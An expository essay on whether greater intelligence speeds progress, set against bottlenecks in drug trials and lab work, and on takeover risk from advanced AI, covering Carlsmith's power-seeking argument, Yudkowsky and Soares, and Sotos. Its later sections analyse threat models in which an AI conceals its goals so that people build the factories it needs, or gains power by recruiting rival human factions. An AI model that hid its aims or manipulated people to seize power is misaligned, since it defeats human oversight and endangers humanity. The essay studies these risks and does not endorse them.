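Better judgement could also replace some experiments in medicine. Suppose a company tests drug candidates one at a time, each trial takes a year, and one candidate in ten works. On average, it will need ten trials to find a drug that works. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in two, it will need only two, which saves eight years without making any trial faster. But even a company that always chose the right candidate would need one trial to show that the drug worked.

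Better drugs can also be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. Suppose a drug improves some measurement by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level needs about 1,050 patients. If the drug works twice as well, the trial needs about 260.

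Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials are slow largely because most of the drugs in them barely work or have unclear effects. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked very well, and regulators cleared them in about nine months.

Amodei asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much more a project would achieve with a little more intelligence and everything else unchanged. Economists ask the same about labour and machines. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei lists several things that could limit the returns to intelligence, including slow experiments, missing data, human rules and the laws of physics. In the short run, these could hold back even a very intelligent system. Over time, he expects it to find ways around most of them, though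 not the laws of physics. It could, for example, invent better laboratory methods.

He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. For that to happen, biologists would have to cut about nine-tenths of the time their work now takes, including much of the time spent on experiments.

The history of CRISPR gives this some support. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists now use to edit genes. Researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody showed how to use it for editing until 2012. Part of that delay came from having too few people thinking about the right question, and AI could make up for that shortage. But an important clue was that the DNA between the repeats matches viral DNA, and researchers could see this only after others had sequenced enough viruses.

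### An enzyme, protein designs and a lung drug

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that resembles the first step in that history. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 hours of work in total. One person working full-time would need ten years to put in that many hours, and would read more slowly.

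In early October, however, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Finding out will probably take laboratory work. Another 950 agents can plan that work, but they can't do it just by thinking.

The find may not have been new either. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.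 If Mestre is right that the findings match, a human team had already done what the agents did, so the result wasn't magical even in the weak sense. It would still be impressive that the agents needed less than a day.

Protein design is a better example of how removing one bottleneck exposes the next. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a target molecule, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* says protein engineers have typically needed months to design one for a new target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes 48-hour sessions in which Claude designed binders for several targets, using up to 12,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Laboratory tests of the designs still take weeks.

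Suppose designing a binder used to take 90 days and testing it takes 28. If AI cuts the design time to two days, the total falls from 118 days to 30, which is about four times faster. Even instant design would save only two more days, so the next step is to speed up the tests. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's designs, says its automated laboratory runs experiments many times faster than scientists do by hand. If testing fell to seven days, the total would be nine days, about 13 times faster than the original 118.

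pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Anthropic's statement that a later model made "aspects of the drug design process" about ten times faster. Design is only an early part of developing a drug, and the later parts take much longer.

One example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks with the drug or a placebo, and compare how quickly their lung capacity declines.

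Insilico said in 2021 that it had gone from a disease target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, the whole process will have taken about eleven years. An AI that found the candidate instantly would have shortened the process by only about a seventh.

Biology accounts for only part of the remaining time. The plan averages about seven patients per centre, so the company could probably recruit faster with more money and more centres. A drug that stopped the decline completely would show its effect sooner, though doctors would still have to watch for side effects that take a year to appear. A superintelligence could therefore speed up drug development considerably, but it probably couldn't produce a proven treatment for a slow disease in a week.

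In computer security, by contrast, testing an idea can take seconds. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK took 60 hours to find. Extreme intelligence would therefore probably bring power much sooner in software than in medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to change.

### AI as normal technology

Even when a new technology works, people need time to adopt it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have large effects over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In a guide to their view later that year, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

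Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Each has its own speed limits. For example, the first commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, many owners just replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

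They also doubt that AI can improve much on humans at some tasks that bring power. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance plays such a large part in forecasting, they argue, that the best human forecasters may already be near the limit.

The argument about adoption is strongest for AI used as a tool. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system's diagnoses, but a system that acts independently could make money online without waiting for a hospital to adopt it. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines a more extreme system that can design its own biological machinery and so no longer needs most of the human economy. Such a system would avoid slow adoption, but it would still have to test its designs.

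### What an overwhelming advantage requires

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that humanity would lose any conflict with it. They are confident that humanity would lose but not about how, much as a club player can expect to lose to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

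This argument requires an overwhelming advantage, but not a different kind of mind. A machine that thought as humans do, only much faster and in millions of copies, would be enough if it could win, even by methods people can understand.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the argument, because they could give people time to respond. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, notes that if a hostile plan requires physical objects that don't exist yet, even a brilliant machine has to wait for them. People might stop it in the meantime, but only if they notice the plan. A machine that concealed its goals could let people build the factories and run the trials it needed, since they would want many of the same things for their own reasons. Slow steps would then delay a catastrophe without making it much less likely.

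### Cortés and Pizarro

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for a takeover by a small force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. The Spaniards were presumably no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so if these are good precedents, a takeover doesn't require superintelligence.

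Historians dispute that a handful of men defeated an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that the Spaniards fought alongside many local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege, and Sotos credits the disease with the defeat. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Other expeditions with similar weapons failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

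Kokotajlo counts the allies as part of the precedent, because the Spaniards exploited existing conflicts and ended up ruling their allies too. He also discusses the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of an epidemic. These cases show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but not how often such attempts succeed. They also suggest that an AI might gain more power by recruiting people who already want to defeat one another than by inventing a weapon nobody can understand.

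### Carlsmith's weaker assumptions

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) doesn't require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at *some* tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on very rapid improvement or on one system dominating the world.

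The argument has six steps:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
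5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The dispute about magical powers mainly affects the fifth step. Someone who thinks bottlenecks are a major constraint might lower its probability from 40% to 10%, reducing the original total to about 1.3%. Someone who expects an overwhelming advantage might raise it to 100%, increasing the total to about 13%. Even the lower total is high for a catastrophe of this size. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman persuasion and forecasting are also relevant to the first step, though Carlsmith's systems could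 gain power through other abilities, such as engineering or research.

Carlsmith is cautious about the comparison with apes. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. More intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, and humans can steer the development of AI, which chimpanzees could never do with human evolution. He still thinks that people should be very careful about creating agents more capable than themselves.

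### Danger without superintelligence

Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks AI could be dangerous enough without superintelligence. He distinguishes a mind from the equipment through which it acts. Stalin, who wasn't superintelligent, killed so many people through the Soviet security apparatus he controlled, and could not have done so from Switzerland. An asteroid could end civilisation with no intelligence at all. Sotos sees the nearer danger as people with "savant" software, which far exceeds human ability in one or a few areas such as biology.

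He supports this with a calculation in which N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a small probability P of doing so in any given year. The median time until one of them does it is about 0.69/(N × P) years. With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is just as likely to do it as any one of these people shortens the median by only 28 days.

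That result depends on the superintelligence being no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with giving 50,000 more people the ability. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median time from 231 years to about 13. Even if 50,000 people already had the ability, it would cut the time from about 14 years to seven. By his formula, superintelligence is unimportant only if it is fairly safe or if people have already made the world extremely dangerous.

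Sotos's point about timing is better. A superintelligence has to be superhuman in virtually all domains, so software that is superhuman in biology alone should come first or at the same time. People with bad intentions could use that software even if no one builds a superintelligence.

The dangers Pinker lists require even less. They include mass unemployment from systems that replace workers, unfair treatment by systems that sort people, and fraud using systems designed to deceive. He expects each to need its own combination of policies and technical fixes, as fires and drownings do.

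If superintelligence is neither different in kind nor magical, Pinker's and Sotos's concerns are unaffected, and most of Carlsmith's argument still holds. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also holds if greater speed, numbers and skill are enough to defeat humanity, but it loses much of its support if the machine would first need years of visible experiments and construction.

Sotos recommends protecting the dangerous equipment itself, so that neither a person nor a machine can misuse it. The United States has spent decades making it harder to launch a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and so far this has worked. He is less hopeful about systems that run on the internet, and notes that nobody has managed to stop the 48 billion automated phone calls Americans receive each year.
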